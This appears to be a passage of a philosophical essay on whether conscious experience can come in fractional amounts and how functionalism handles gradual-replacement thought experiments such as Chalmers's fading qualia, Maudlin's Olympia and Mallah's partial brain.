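# Degrees and fractional amounts of conscious experience, and whether functionalism can allow them

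## What it could mean to have a fraction of a conscious experience

Philosophers of mind disagree about whether conscious experience can come in amounts smaller than one. People ordinarily assume that a creature at a given moment either feels something or feels nothing, and that a pain, strong or weak, is one pain. Since about 1980, a number of philosophers have challenged this assumption by describing brains and computers that change in tiny steps, from a system with experiences to a system with none, or from one system to two. Perhaps a system partway through such a change has part of an experience, or three tenths of one, or perhaps there is no fact about whether it has one.

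Such answers are a problem for functionalism, the view that a state counts as a pain or a thought because of what it does, whatever material it occurs in. A functionalist who accepts fractions of experience has to explain how the amount of experience could decrease while a person keeps thinking and saying the same things. To state this problem precisely, we need to define a few terms and be careful with the word "less".

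### Experience and what it depends on

"Consciousness" here means phenomenal consciousness. A creature is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. Andrew Lee, in *The Light & the Room*, contrasts a reader, for whom seeing the page and hearing the room feel a certain way, with a rock, which has a colour, a shape and a density but no feelings. Consciousness in this sense differs from being awake, responding to one's surroundings and being aware of oneself, since a dreamer may do none of these and still have experiences. "Experience" means the same thing, and Godfrey-Smith (2021), in *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience*, prefers it because "consciousness" suggests a sophistication that an animal's feelings may lack. Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a burn hurts, qualia.

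Nearly everyone in the debate accepts that experience supervenes on the physical, which means that two things cannot differ in their experiences without differing physically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a forger who copies an El Greco molecule for molecule. The copy will sell for less than the original and was painted by someone else, but it must have the same colours and shapes, because those cannot change without a change in the paint. In the same way, if a person's pain has changed, something physical has changed too. But things can differ physically without differing mentally, as a washing machine and a paper bag do, since neither has a mind.

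Even most dualists can accept supervenience, if they read the "cannot" as a matter of natural law. The thesis also leaves open which physical differences matter, and functionalism is one answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple functionalist theory, on which pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to end the state, anxiety and, unless some stronger desire gets in the way, wincing or moaning. In humans, the firing of certain nerve fibres may play this role. If some silicon part plays the same role in a Martian, then on this theory the Martian is in pain too.

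David Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, makes the idea of a role more exact. To describe a system's functional organization, one lists a number of components and the possible states of each, then says how each component's state depends on the earlier states of all the components and on outside inputs, and how the system's outputs depend on those earlier states. The description leaves out what the components are made of. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share an organization detailed enough to fix how they are disposed to behave, and are in corresponding states. Chalmers holds that, given the actual laws of nature, functional isomorphs have the same experiences. Many functionalists make the stronger claim that being in pain just is being in a state with the right role, so no possible world could contain the role without the pain.

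Computationalism is the form of functionalism on which running the right program is enough for experience. A program here is a table of rules that specify, for each state and input, the next state and the output. A turnstile follows a very short table. A coin unlocks it when it is locked, and pushing it when it is unlocked lets a person through and locks it again. Nobody thinks that a turnstile feels anything, but computationalists think that running some vastly longer table would be enough for experience. In *Quantity of experience*, Nick Bostrom (2006) assumes a weak version, on which a powerful enough digital computer running a suitable program would in fact have experiences, whether or not this is a necessary truth.

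A physical object implements a table of rules when its states depend on its inputs and on one another in the way the table specifies. A steel turnstile and an electronic gate can implement the same table, because both respond to coins and pushes as it specifies. A film of a turnstile does not implement the table, even though it shows "locked" and "unlocked" in the right order, because a coin would make no difference to the next frame. Several of the arguments about fractions of an experience depend on how much of this dependence a system needs, and how reliable it has to be.

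### Five ways to have less pain

Suppose a woman has burned her hand on a stove. Her palm stings, her thumb throbs, and she is running cold water over both. Someone claims that she has less conscious experience now than she had a minute ago. The claim could mean at least five things.

The most ordinary way to understand a fraction of a pain is as a fainter pain. Chalmers describes experience fading in this way in Joe, an imagined man partway through having his neurons replaced with silicon chips. Joe sees a tepid pink where an ordinary spectator sees bright red, and feels "the mildest twinge" where the other has a throbbing headache. The content of experience can also become poorer, so that shades that used to look different now look alike. These are all changes in what the experience is like, and a faint pain is still a whole experience of a faint pain. Lee (2020, *Does sentience come in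 degrees?*) counts intensity, duration, complexity and precision among the features of experience that come in degrees, but he thinks this leaves open whether experience itself does. He compares experiences to trees, which vary in height, age and number of leaves, though no tree is more of a tree than another.

Or a nurse has given the woman a sedative. Her thoughts come slowly, the sound of the tap recedes along with the pain, and she answers questions late or not at all. Her overall state of consciousness has dropped. Bostrom describes the slide into dreamless sleep or anaesthesia as a stream of awareness that breaks into fragments, which become briefer, scarcer and more diffuse until nothing is left. People naturally describe a drowsy patient as less conscious, but philosophers dispute whether one creature can literally be more conscious than another. Some have denied that the question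 makes sense, while Lee and Mankowitz, in *The Gradability of ‘Conscious’*, argue that it does. If it does, the woman's pain might become less conscious without becoming less intense. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* includes the question of whether pains of a fixed intensity could differ in their degree of consciousness.

A third reading is that some parts of her experience have gone while the others remain. Her experience included the sting in her palm, the throb in her thumb, the heat and the awfulness, along with the noise of the water and a bad mood left over from the morning. Godfrey-Smith argues that ordinary human experience has a broad profile, with perceptual, emotional and energetic sides, and that much of it lies outside the focus of attention. If the throb disappeared and everything else stayed at full strength, the woman would have partial consciousness.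 John Searle described an extreme case in 1992, quoted by Bostrom. As surgeons replace a patient's brain with silicon, the area of his experience shrinks until he is going blind, and he hears his own voice, out of his control, report a red object in front of him. The line between missing parts and poorer content is not always clear, since a lost distinction between two shades might or might not count as a missing part. But the two are distinct in simple cases, because a pain can lose its throb without the sting getting any weaker, or all its parts can weaken together.

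Bostrom's own proposal is odder. The woman is wide awake, her palm stings and her thumb throbs exactly as before, and no part of the experience is missing, yet the quantity of pain has fallen from one unit to 0.3. Bostrom explains this by comparison with a case involving two people. If two women have exactly similar pains, there is more pain than if only one of them does, although neither woman's pain feels any worse because of the other's. The fall from 1 to 0.3 is meant to be the same kind of change, without the restriction to whole numbers. English has no good word for this dimension, and Bostrom warns that "intensity" misleads because an intense pain feels different from a mild one. A fractional quantity of pain feels just like the full amount, so the woman could not notice the drop by attending to her hand.

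Finally, there may be no fact about whether she is in pain. One grain of sand is not a heap and a pile of ten thousand is, but for some piles in between, neither "heap" nor "not a heap" is correct. If experience works the same way, then at some stage in the slow destruction of the woman's brain it would be neither determinately true nor determinately false that she feels anything. Philosophers call this a borderline case of experience. It differs from ignorance, as when doctors can't tell whether a patient in a coma feels anything even though there is a fact about it. It also differs from a very faint experience, which, as Lee points out, is still definitely an experience, just as a dim light is definitely on.

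Whether a property comes in degrees is independent of whether it has borderline cases. Some things have more mass than others, yet everything either has mass or lacks it. The word "scientist" has borderline cases, although nobody is "more scientist" than a colleague. So Bostrom can say that a system has 0.3 of a pain and also that it definitely has pain. Degrees also don't have to be smooth. Lee imagines a dimmer switch with ten fixed settings, which changes the brightness in steps.

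### The pull of gradual change

The main reason to posit in-between amounts of experience is that the things experience depends on change gradually. Godfrey-Smith argues that senses and nervous systems evolved by small modifications, so if materialism is true, it seems that felt experience also arose gradually and must have been partly present at some stages. If the biology changed smoothly but experience switched on suddenly, that would look dualistic, as if something extra had arrived from elsewhere. He allows that the biology itself might have changed abruptly, as water does when it freezes, which would avoid this problem. He also denies that gradualism commits anyone to finding traces of feeling in bacteria, just as saying that height comes in degrees doesn't commit anyone to counting more people as tall.

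The same argument applies to a single brain. Lee imagines somebody removing one atom at a time from a person's head. The person is definitely conscious at the start and definitely not at the end, so if there are no borderline cases, removing some single atom must have ended their consciousness. Chalmers makes the point with a neuron and the chip that replaces it. If experience vanished at a single replacement, swapping the two back and forth would make a whole field of experience disappear and reappear. It is also unclear why the threshold would fall at one place, such as when half the neurons have been replaced, rather than another. Bostrom considers a computer whose parts become less reliable in small steps, with no obvious point at which it stops running its program.

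As described so far, each of these cases could fit more than one of the five senses. An early animal with "partly present" experience might have had feeble feelings, or only a few of the kinds that later animals had, or there might have been no fact about whether it felt anything. Intuition also gives some reason to doubt that this last kind of case, the borderline case, is possible. Lee finds such cases hard, and maybe impossible, to conceive. He does not treat this as decisive, because people once found it equally obvious that everything is either alive or not, and modern biology has since made sense of borderline cases such as viruses.

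### The dilemma for functionalists

If the amount of experience the woman at the sink has fell while she went on swearing, wincing and describing her pain just as before, her functional organization would either have stayed the same or changed.

If the causal roles of her states have stayed the same while her feeling has changed, functionalism is false, because it holds that those roles determine what she feels. Chalmers's claim about the laws of nature is also false if the case could really happen and isn't merely coherent. Supervenience could still be true, because a physical difference, such as silicon in place of a neuron, may explain the change. A philosopher who thinks that pain requires living tissue can therefore accept this outcome.

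If her organization has changed, her case doesn't yet refute functionalism, but a functionalist has two things to explain. The first is which difference in organization reduces the experience, and why that one does. Sedation isn't puzzling, because the drug plainly alters what her brain does, as her slow answers show. Differences that don't affect her behaviour are more puzzling. They are possible because a physical system has functional organization at many levels, so two brains can match at a coarse level and differ at a finer one. Two brains can also differ in how a component would have responded to a different input, even if that input never comes.

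The functionalist also has to explain why the person in pain does not report the change. On a functionalist account, her judgement about her pain is a state with a causal role. If the change does not affect the states that produce her beliefs and her words, she will still believe that her hand hurts as much as before.

How awkward this is depends on what "less" means. If her pain has become fainter or lost its throb, then a clear-headed woman with only a tingle in her hand is sincerely complaining of agony, and that needs explaining. If only the quantity has dropped, in Bostrom's sense, we should expect her not to report a change, because nothing feels different to her, but it is hard to say what there is less of. If it has become indeterminate whether she feels anything, the functionalist has to explain what she is doing when she says, with complete confidence, that it hurts.

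## Replacing neurons one by one, and the argument that experience cannot fade (1980–1996)

The idea of replacing a brain piece by piece entered this debate through a dispute about meaning. In 1980 John Searle argued that running a program could never be enough for understanding. He thought understanding depends on causal powers that brains have and that water pipes running the same program would lack. In a short commentary, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn replied by imagining that surgeons replace more and more of your brain cells with chips, each giving the same outputs for the same inputs as the cell it replaces. If Searle were right, Pylyshyn wrote, you would probably keep talking as you do now, but eventually you would stop meaning anything by it. What other people took for words would only be noises that the circuits made you produce. Pylyshyn found this consequence astonishing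 and meant it as an objection to Searle.

The philosopher Steven Savitt discussed a similar case in 1982, and Cuda (1985) developed one into a full argument. Cuda's patient, Fred, has a series of operations, and in the first, surgeons remove one neuron. Instead of chips, Cuda imagined a large pool of homunculi, tiny people who are expert in neurophysiology and carry devices that can read and change a neuron's state. He was arguing against physicalists like Searle, who reject functionalism because it attributes conscious states to things like water pipes. These physicalists agree that Fred is conscious before the first operation but deny that a crowd of homunculi doing the work of his brain would be, so they must explain what happens to Fred in between.

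In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle accepted much of what his critics had found absurd. He imagined a patient whose neurons are gradually replaced with silicon implants. As the patient goes blind, he hears his own voice report a red object. He knows what is happening to him and wants to cry out. Searle supposed that this could go on until no experience remained, while an observer saw no change throughout. He also considered the possibility that the implants would slowly paralyse the patient. That would not be a problem for functionalists, because the silicon would then have failed to copy the organization of the original brain.

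### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers wanted to show that nothing like this would happen to a patient whose organization stayed the same. He published the Fading Qualia argument in 1995 and repeated it in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). It supports his principle of organizational invariance, which says that functional isomorphs have the same experiences. Chalmers assumes that the principle is false and tries to derive an unbelievable conclusion.

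The argument starts with a man at a basketball game. Mogensen (2025) calls him Dave in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*. The players wear bright red and yellow, the crowd is shouting, and Dave has a throbbing headache.

1. Suppose that Robot, a functional isomorph of Dave with silicon chips for neurons, has no experience at all.
2. A series of systems leads from Dave to Robot. In each system, chips do the work of one more neuron than in the system before it, and every system is a functional isomorph of Dave.
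3. Since Dave has vivid experience and Robot has none, experience must either vanish at a single step in the series or fade over a number of steps.
4. It is very implausible that experience would vanish at a single step.
5. It is very implausible that experience would fade while functional organization stayed the same.
6. So it is very implausible that Robot has no experience.

In Chalmers's series, the first chip has tiny transducers that convert incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones and convert its output back. When a neighbouring neuron also becomes a chip, a digital link can replace the transducers between them. The silicon region grows until no neurons remain. If other brain cells, such as glia, turn out to matter, they become chips too.

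Chalmers thinks experience would not vanish at a single step, mainly because the fundamental laws we know contain no such jumps. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers 2014) restates the argument and adds another reason. If replacing one component would supposedly end all experience, we could instead replace that component in ten smaller parts. Experience would then either fade over the ten replacements or vanish at one of them, in which case we could divide that part again. Anyone who defends sudden disappearance must eventually say that a change in one minuscule component can take someone from rich experience to none.

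Mogensen discusses an attempt by Sebastián and Martínez (2024) to make a sudden loss of experience plausible. Let H be the vividness of an experience and L the number of active neurons on some suitable scale, and suppose that H changes at the rate LH + H³ − H⁵. Vividness stays constant when this expression equals zero, which is always the case at H = 0. When L is above −¼, there is also a stable positive value of H, which is 1 at L = 0 and falls to about 0.71 as L approaches −¼. Below −¼ there is no positive value at which H stays constant, so losing a few more neurons makes vividness drop to zero.

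Mogensen objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think that vividness obeys an equation like this. He also points out that H still passes through every value between 0.71 and zero as it falls. The patient would therefore have a faded experience, though perhaps very briefly. Vividness would also have dropped from 1 to 0.71 before the collapse while the patient reported no change, so the model contains the kind of fading that Chalmers finds incredible.

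### Why Joe cannot notice

Joe is about halfway along the series and sees tepid pink where Dave sees bright red. He exclaims about the bright uniforms, and he may complain about the noise although he experiences only a distant rumble. If asked to sort slightly different reds, he will do it as well as Dave and say that they look different, though in his experience many of them look the same.

For Joe to notice that something was wrong, something would have to happen in him that doesn't happen in Dave. He might hesitate, look at the uniforms again, or think that the colours seem washed out, but any of these would require some of his components to affect one another differently from Dave's. Every chip passes on exactly what the missing neuron would have, so Joe's processing matches Dave's at every step. Dave notices nothing wrong, so neither does Joe. If functional organization determines what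 someone believes, Joe also believes that he is seeing bright red.

Chalmers accepts that experience can fade or be poorer in ordinary cases, because function changes along with it. People dropping off to sleep do not believe that they are wide awake and having intense experiences. A dog has poorer colour experience than a human, but it is also worse at telling colours apart.

Searle's patient differs from Joe because he has true beliefs about his blindness, although they have no effect on what he says. Chalmers thinks that nothing in the patient could support these beliefs. The surviving neurons are doing what they would have done without the operation, when they helped to support thoughts about a basketball game. Nor can Searle suppose that the chips are thinking the horrified thoughts. Searle might answer that what a person believes also depends on what his brain is made of, as he had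 argued about understanding in 1980. That could explain why the patient would lose some of his old thoughts, but it is much harder to see how it would give him new and accurate thoughts about his predicament. Someone who believes that experience can fade therefore does better to accept Joe, who is content and wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing.

### How well people know their own experience

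Chalmers's case against Joe rests on the claim that conscious beings who are rational, are paying attention and have the right concepts can form reasonable judgements about their own experience. He means this as an empirical generalization. He admits that Joe's condition may involve no contradiction, and that an opponent can simply accept that such people could exist. He thinks only that this is harder to believe than the claim that Robot has experiences.

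People with Anton syndrome look like a counterexample, since they are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers, who calls this blindness denial, replies that they are not fully rational. The way they form beliefs is impaired, and he says a person in that condition might just as well believe that he is Napoleon. Joe, by contrast, has coherent beliefs and seems entirely sensible in conversation. Mogensen thinks that Chalmers still needs to explain why Joe's condition should be so much harder to accept than one that actually occurs.

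A blind patient will fail when a doctor holds up a card and asks for its colour, whereas Joe will pass. This difference helps Chalmers, because the patient's mistake is part of a breakdown that others can detect. But it also weakens his evidence. If people like Joe existed, nobody could identify them from what they say and do, so the fact that doctors have never reported one is little reason to think there are none.

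According to Mogensen, Ned Block argues in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023) that the processes Joe uses to introspect are misfiring completely, and that this is naturally described as a pathology. Chalmers had claimed that Joe has no functional pathology because, as a functional isomorph, his processes work as well as the original person's. Block finds this question-begging. The two sides disagree about whether functional organization settles what a person experiences, so Chalmers cannot assume that it settles whether introspection is working. Similarly, the fuel gauges in two cars can be in identical condition and show the same reading, but if one tank is full and the other empty, only one gauge can be right, and you cannot find out which by looking at the gauges.

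Block seems to be right about the word "pathology". Chalmers could drop it and claim only that anyone with the functional organization of a healthy, rational person judges his experiences more or less correctly. But our evidence for that comes from people with ordinary neurons, and someone who thinks that neurons matter will not extend it to silicon. Such a person already distrusts what Robot says about its experience and would need a reason to trust Joe. Chalmers's reason is that Joe is conscious, whereas Robot would have no conscious subject who could be mistaken. But it is not obvious why having a little experience should make someone reliable about how much he has. Mogensen agrees that the argument needs a firmer basis at this point, although he finds it obvious that something bizarre is going on in Joe's case and would not be surprised if someone repaired the argument.

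Some neuroscience also gives reason to doubt the claim about introspection. According to Victor Lamme's theory, local activity at the back of the brain can be enough for visual experience, even if the person cannot report it. If Lamme is right, what healthy people experience can differ from what they judge they are experiencing, even when none of their neurons have been replaced. His theory is controversial, however, and failing to report an experience is a smaller error than sincerely describing, with full attention, a vivid experience that you are not having.

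### Dancing qualia

At best, the Fading Qualia argument establishes that Robot has experiences, which might be quite unlike Dave's. Robot could see blue where Dave sees red, and the systems between them could see intermediate colours, without anyone being wrong about how vivid or varied his experience was. Chalmers designed the Dancing Qualia argument to exclude this. If experience changes from red to blue along the series, two systems that differ in no more than a tenth of their parts must have noticeably different experiences, because ten unnoticeable steps cannot lead from red to blue. Chalmers imagines installing the silicon circuit that makes the difference in the first system's head, as a backup for the neural circuit that does the same job, with a switch between them. Each flip of the switch changes how an apple on the desk looks to the subject, from red to blue or back. He notices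 nothing, even if he is paying full attention, because his functional organization is the same as it would have been without the flip. The same set-up can make an experience alternate between vivid and tepid, so it also counts against an unconscious Robot. Chalmers originally considered this the more powerful argument, but by 2010, as Mogensen notes, he had come to think that Fading Qualia was stronger.

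Anyone who accepts dancing qualia has trouble ruling them out in our own case. The molecules in our brains change all the time while our functional organization stays roughly the same, so if experience depended on such details, our colour experiences might be changing right now without our noticing. Chalmers thinks we dismiss this possibility because we assume that people can notice large changes in their experience, but a believer in dancing qualia has given up that assumption. A biological theorist can resist part of this argument, since a neuron remains a living cell when some of its molecules change, while a chip was never alive. Chalmers sees no principled reason to draw the line at living cells, but someone who thinks experience requires living tissue will disagree.

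Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, rejects the argument for a simpler reason. If the front of the brain receives exactly the same input from the back either way, he finds it "not at all absurd" that introspection would miss a real difference in experience. A commenter on his post defended Chalmers by pointing out that the supposed absurdity was never a contradiction. That is true, but the two philosophers still disagree about what is plausible, and an experiment would not settle the matter. Chalmers himself remarks that there would be no point in performing it, since he knows he would report a constant red, though he thinks the result would still be hard to dispute. But he would make the same report whether or not his colours had danced, so it could not favour either hypothesis.

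The same problem affects a prediction in *Mind Uploading*. Chalmers expects most people to stop doubting once their friends and relatives have had some of their neurons replaced with chips and still behave normally. He is probably right about what people would believe, but normal behavior wouldn't show that they were correct, because a patient like Joe, whose experience has faded, would behave normally too.

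### What the argument leaves open

Even if the argument succeeds, it covers only what can happen under the actual laws of nature, which is less than some functionalists want. An unconscious Robot might still be logically possible. Chalmers calls his conclusion nonreductive functionalism, and it is compatible with some forms of dualism. If no silicon device could do the work of a neuron, organizational invariance might still be true, but there would be no silicon isomorphs for it to apply to.

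The conclusion applies to any isomorph that is possible, even one very unlike a brain. Chalmers imagines replacing the chips with homunculi, then giving each homunculus more tasks, with written records of each component's state, until a single homunculus does everything. He thinks that if the causal organization survives all this, so do the experiences, although they would not belong to the homunculus.

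The argument works best against fading that would make a person's reports false. Joe says that his colours are bright and varied when they are dull and uniform. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers describes fading as a loss of complexity, in which someone might stop seeing while still hearing, or see only in black and white. This person would be mistaken too. So if Chalmers is right about introspection, experience cannot become fainter, poorer or incomplete while functional organization stays the same. But Bostrom later claimed that the quantity of an experience can fall while its quality stays the same. A version of Joe with 0.3 of a bright red experience would then be right to call it bright red.

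Some critics suspected that the argument was a version of the old puzzle in which removing one grain at a time seems to prove that a single grain of sand is a heap. Chalmers replies that he never assumes that one neuron makes no difference. He allows that experience might fade along a continuum, and gives a separate reason for thinking that the cases in the middle could not occur. He does assume that Joe, the person in those middle cases, would definitely have some dim experience. Mogensen replies that it may be indeterminate whether Joe has any experience.

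Finally, the argument applies only if every replacement part would respond to any input as the original would have, including inputs that never arrive. Changing only the responses to those inputs would alter the system's functional organization without altering anything that actually happened in it. Mark Bishop later applied Chalmers's reasoning to such changes to argue against computationalism.

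## Unused circuits, missing parts and partial consciousness (1989–2009)

Computationalists have a reason to think that a person's experience could depend on how parts of his brain would have responded to signals that never came, strange as that may seem. Without some requirement of this kind, almost anything would run almost any program.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, explains the problem using a simple machine of Alan Turing's. A wheel with three positions clicks from one to the next every second unless someone applies a brake, and a lamp comes on in the third position. If nobody touches the brake, the wheel goes through positions 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. A car's mileage counter clicking from 1 to 6 goes through the same states in the same order if we label readings 1 and 4 "first position", 2 and 5 "second position", and 3 and 6 "third position". Hilary Putnam argued in 1988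 that such labeling works for any physical object that is open to its surroundings, because the object is never in exactly the same state twice. One could label the successive states of a rock to match the steps of any program.

If going through the right states in the right order were enough to run a program, and running the right program were enough for pain, every rock would be in pain. The usual way to avoid this conclusion is to require counterfactual dependence, meaning that if the inputs or earlier states had been different, the later states would have differed as the program specifies. If someone had applied the brake after two seconds, the wheel would have stayed where it was, but nothing about the mileage counter corresponds to this. The wheel's table has six entries, one for each position with the brake on or off, and the counter matches only the three that the run used. The film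 of a turnstile and a recording of a computer's states lack counterfactual dependence too. A computationalist who requires it has to accept that whether a system is in pain can depend on what it would have done in circumstances that never arose.

### Maudlin's machine

In *Computation and Consciousness*, Maudlin (1989) tried to show that it is absurd to think running the right program is enough for consciousness, by asking how little a machine could do while still running it.

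Maudlin starts with an ordinary computer, Klara, running a program that is supposed to be enough for an experience such as a toothache. Klara could be made of anything, but he imagines clockwork, perhaps as large as the solar system. Its memory is a row of water troughs, each either full or empty. Klara moves from trough to trough, checks for water, and fills or empties each one as the program requires.

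Maudlin first rearranges the troughs in the order Klara visits them during the toothache. If Klara returns to a trough, he adds a second one further along and connects them with a pipe, so that they count as a single unit of memory. Klara now only has to move to the right.

Next, he replaces Klara with a simple arm that travels along the row. A hose on the arm fills the troughs that Klara would have filled, and the arm knocks against rods that open the drains of the troughs that Klara would have emptied. The water levels change exactly as before. But the arm would do the same things whatever the troughs contained, so it is not running Klara's program, and a computationalist should say that it has no toothache.

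Finally, Maudlin puts a float in each trough and connects it by a chain to its own copy of Klara. Each copy is set at the step Klara would have reached at that trough, and a wooden block jams its gears. If a trough is full when it should be empty, or the reverse, the float moves, the chain pulls out the block, and that copy of Klara takes over from the arm. Maudlin calls the whole assembly Olympia. Olympia does what the program requires whatever the troughs contain, so it is running the program and, according to the computationalist, has a toothache.

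In the actual run, however, every trough contains what it should, so the floats stay still and the copies of Klara never move. Apart from the latches that release the floats, only the arm and the water move, just as before. The computationalist therefore has to say that this activity comes with a toothache if a lot of motionless machinery is connected to it, but not otherwise.

This doesn't violate supervenience as Section 1 defined it, because Olympia and the bare arm differ physically. Maudlin relies on a stronger principle, that what someone feels at a given time depends only on the physical activity at that time. An object that does nothing and affects nothing then couldn't add or remove a toothache. He supports this with two variations. In the first, somebody hangs a thin piece of metal between the gears of each copy, without touching them. The copies would now jam if anything released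 them, so Olympia no longer runs the program and the toothache should be gone. In the second, the chains slowly rust until they would snap if a float pulled on them. At some moment the toothache ends, although Olympia's activity hasn't changed.

The rusting chains also raise the question of fractional consciousness. If the chains fail one at a time, each failure leaves Olympia unable to respond correctly to one more possible difference in the troughs. With half the chains still sound, it would follow the program in some circumstances and go wrong in others. If running the program produces the toothache, it is unclear what such a machine would feel.

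Maudlin's argument leaves open whether a brain made of silicon or water pipes could be conscious because of the causes actually at work in it, so he does not conclude that only living brains can have experiences. He thinks only a computationalist needs the idle copies of Klara, and a functionalist who cares about what actually produces behaviour can ignore them.

### Barnes and Klein

Barnes (1991), in *The Causal History of Computational Activity*, replied that Olympia isn't computing, because a system computes something from an input only if the input is an active cause of what the system does. In Olympia, the water levels don't push the arm along or determine which troughs it fills. This seems a good reason to set Olympia aside, and computationalists can easily accept it, because in ordinary computers the data do help to cause the next step.

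But ordinary brains and computers also have idle parts. Maudlin imagines recording a brain's activity twice, with every neuron firing in exactly the same pattern both times. Between the recordings, someone cuts a connection that plays no part in either. The inputs are active causes both times, so Barnes's condition doesn't distinguish the two cases. If running a program also requires the right response to every possible input, the person might have an experience the first time and none the second, which is hard to believe.

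Colin Klein offers a way to avoid this result. On his account, which Bostrom also considers, whether a system runs a program depends on the dispositions of its parts, such as a wire's disposition to conduct a signal or a gate's disposition to block one. A glass is fragile because of its own makeup, whether or not a hammer is nearby. In the same way, a system can run a program on the input it actually receives without extra machinery for other inputs. Cutting the unused connection would then not change the experience. In a later paper, *Olympia and Other O-Machines*, Klein allows that Olympia computes but classes it with what Turing called O-machines, which get some of their answers from an "oracle" instead of working them out in ordinary steps. Klein therefore thinks that Olympia is no threat to arguments about ordinary Turing machines.

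Bartlett (2012), in *Computational Theories of Conscious Experience*, argues that Klein's attempt fails and that computationalists must still either credit nearly everything with experience or let idle structure matter. One difficulty is that the problem can recur within a single part. Suppose a gate only has to let signals through during a particular run. Welding it open would not change what it does in that run, but it would remove the gate's disposition to block signals. Either the weld makes no difference to experience, in which case we could weld every part until the machine can only replay one sequence, or a disposition that the gate never used matters.

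### Bishop's clockwork robot

Bishop used such small changes, along with Chalmers's own reasoning about fading, to argue against computationalism. His first robot runs a program with the same fine-grained organization as some system that has experiences. It points its camera at a red square and keeps reporting that the square is red. A second robot goes through the same states, but in a fixed sequence that could not have gone differently. If counterfactual dependence is necessary for experience, the first robot sees red and the second experiences nothing.

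Bishop turns the first robot into the second gradually, by deleting the program's branches for inputs that the robot doesn't receive. Each robot in the series goes through the same states as the one before it and says the same things about the square. It lacks only some instructions that neither robot ever uses. Bishop finds it implausible that losing these could make the robot's experience any less bright. He therefore argues that the clockwork robot must see red just as the first one does, and that counterfactual dependence doesn't matter. But the rock's states also match the clockwork robot's under suitable labels, so the rock would have to see red too. Bishop concludes that functionalism attributes experience to far too many things.

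Chalmers answered that beliefs would disappear along the series too. He had found Joe hard to accept because Joe is a rational person who is wrong about his own experience. A robot that can only play out one sequence is more like a wind-up toy, and it plausibly has no beliefs to be wrong about. This fits our ordinary view of belief, since we expect someone who believes that a square is red to be ready to pick out a matching square, and to change her mind if somebody paints the first one green.

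Bishop had tried to block this reply by imagining a broken link from the first robot's camera, which leaves its memory always holding the image of a red square. The robot would then call everything red, but its program would be unchanged, so Bishop thinks its experience would continue, as in a hallucination. Chalmers accepts that a system cut off from the world can be conscious, because its inner processes can still respond to one another in the right ways. He compares an ordinary person, a blind person and a humanoid whose brain states follow a single preset series, and thinks it most plausible that only the humanoid lacks experience.

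Belief depends on unused capacities, but it is less clear why experience should. Maudlin grants that intelligence, unlike tickles and itches, seems to depend on what a person would do. Chalmers replies that it is hard to see how any physical property could affect experience, so dispositions pose no special problem. This is a fair reply for someone who thinks a basic law of nature links the physical to experience, but it is less help to someone who hopes to explain experience as nothing more than what a system does.

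Mallah, in *The partial brain thought experiment* (2009), found a different gap in Chalmers's answer. He describes Bishop's series as replacing working components with dummies. Each dummy goes through a fixed sequence of states, whatever signals it receives, and passes on the signals that the original would have sent. Suppose dummies replace the visual system first and leave the parts that support beliefs about experience untouched. The robot can still think and still seems to believe that it is seeing red. If it no longer sees anything, it is mistaken about its experience, and Chalmers can't say that its beliefs have all disappeared.

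### Removing the parts altogether

Mallah accepts that the robot would be mistaken. He thinks the dummies distract us, because for a computationalist they contribute nothing except the signals they send to the working parts. We might as well take them out and deliver those signals in some other way. This gives his Partial Brain argument:

1. Remove part of a working brain. Wherever it was connected to the rest, deliver exactly the signals it would have sent, so that the rest works just as it would have in the whole brain.
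2. Continue removing parts in this way, leaving smaller and smaller partial brains.
3. The person's experience cannot stay the same while the brain disappears.
4. It is implausible that the experience would vanish suddenly.
5. So less and less of it must remain, although nothing in the remaining brain can register the loss.

Like Joe, the remaining brain cannot register the loss, because its neurons go on working as before. When the surgeons remove a part that supports a belief, the belief goes too, but until then the person has no reason to revise it. If the parts that support his beliefs about his experience outlast his visual system, he will believe that he sees when he does not.

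Mallah illustrates this with a man who adds 23 and 45 in his head. He adds the 3 and the 5 to get 8, adds the 2 and the 4 to get 6, and thinks "23 plus 45 equals 68. I didn't need to carry the one." Now suppose that the part of his brain that handled the units is gone, but the rest still receives the signal that part would have sent, indicating that there is nothing to carry. He thinks "2_ plus 4_ equals 6_. I didn't need to carry the one." The blanks are only for the reader. The man doesn't notice them, because that would require the remaining parts to do something they didn't do in the intact brain. He believes he has added two two-digit numbers, but he knows nothing about 3 plus 5.

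If this is right, Bishop's conclusion doesn't follow. The robot with dummy components would have the experience that its remaining working parts would have on their own, and this experience would shrink as dummies replaced more of those parts. It would be partial but not necessarily faint.

Mallah's case also shows which difference in organization is supposed to reduce the experience. If the first number had been 27, an intact brain would have added 7 and 5, carried the one, and reached 72. The partial brain would still have received the signal that there was nothing to carry, and would have put a 6 in the tens place. So its functional organization has changed, even though the remaining parts actually do all the same things. A functionalist can therefore accept that the experience has changed.

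If a computer worked out the missing signals by simulating the units part and responding to the rest of the brain, it would be doing the man's sum for him. A functionalist would then say that the surgeons had replaced the part and that no experience need be missing, so a partial brain needs signals from something like a recording, or from an extraordinary coincidence. Mallah describes such signals as highly specific and normally improbable. A thought experiment can stipulate them, but nobody supplies them after ordinary brain damage, which is therefore at best a rough guide to what would happen.

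### Whether a part keeps its share

The argument so far supports only the claim that less experience remains. To conclude that some parts of the experience disappear while others stay as they were, Mallah must also assume that a working part of the brain keeps its share of the experience when the rest is gone.

One reason to accept this is that the part is doing exactly what it did before. If its contribution depends on its own activity and dispositions, as Klein's account suggests, removing something elsewhere shouldn't change that contribution. Another reason is that people who lose their sight through damage to the visual parts of the brain can still hear, so a large part of experience can survive the loss of another.

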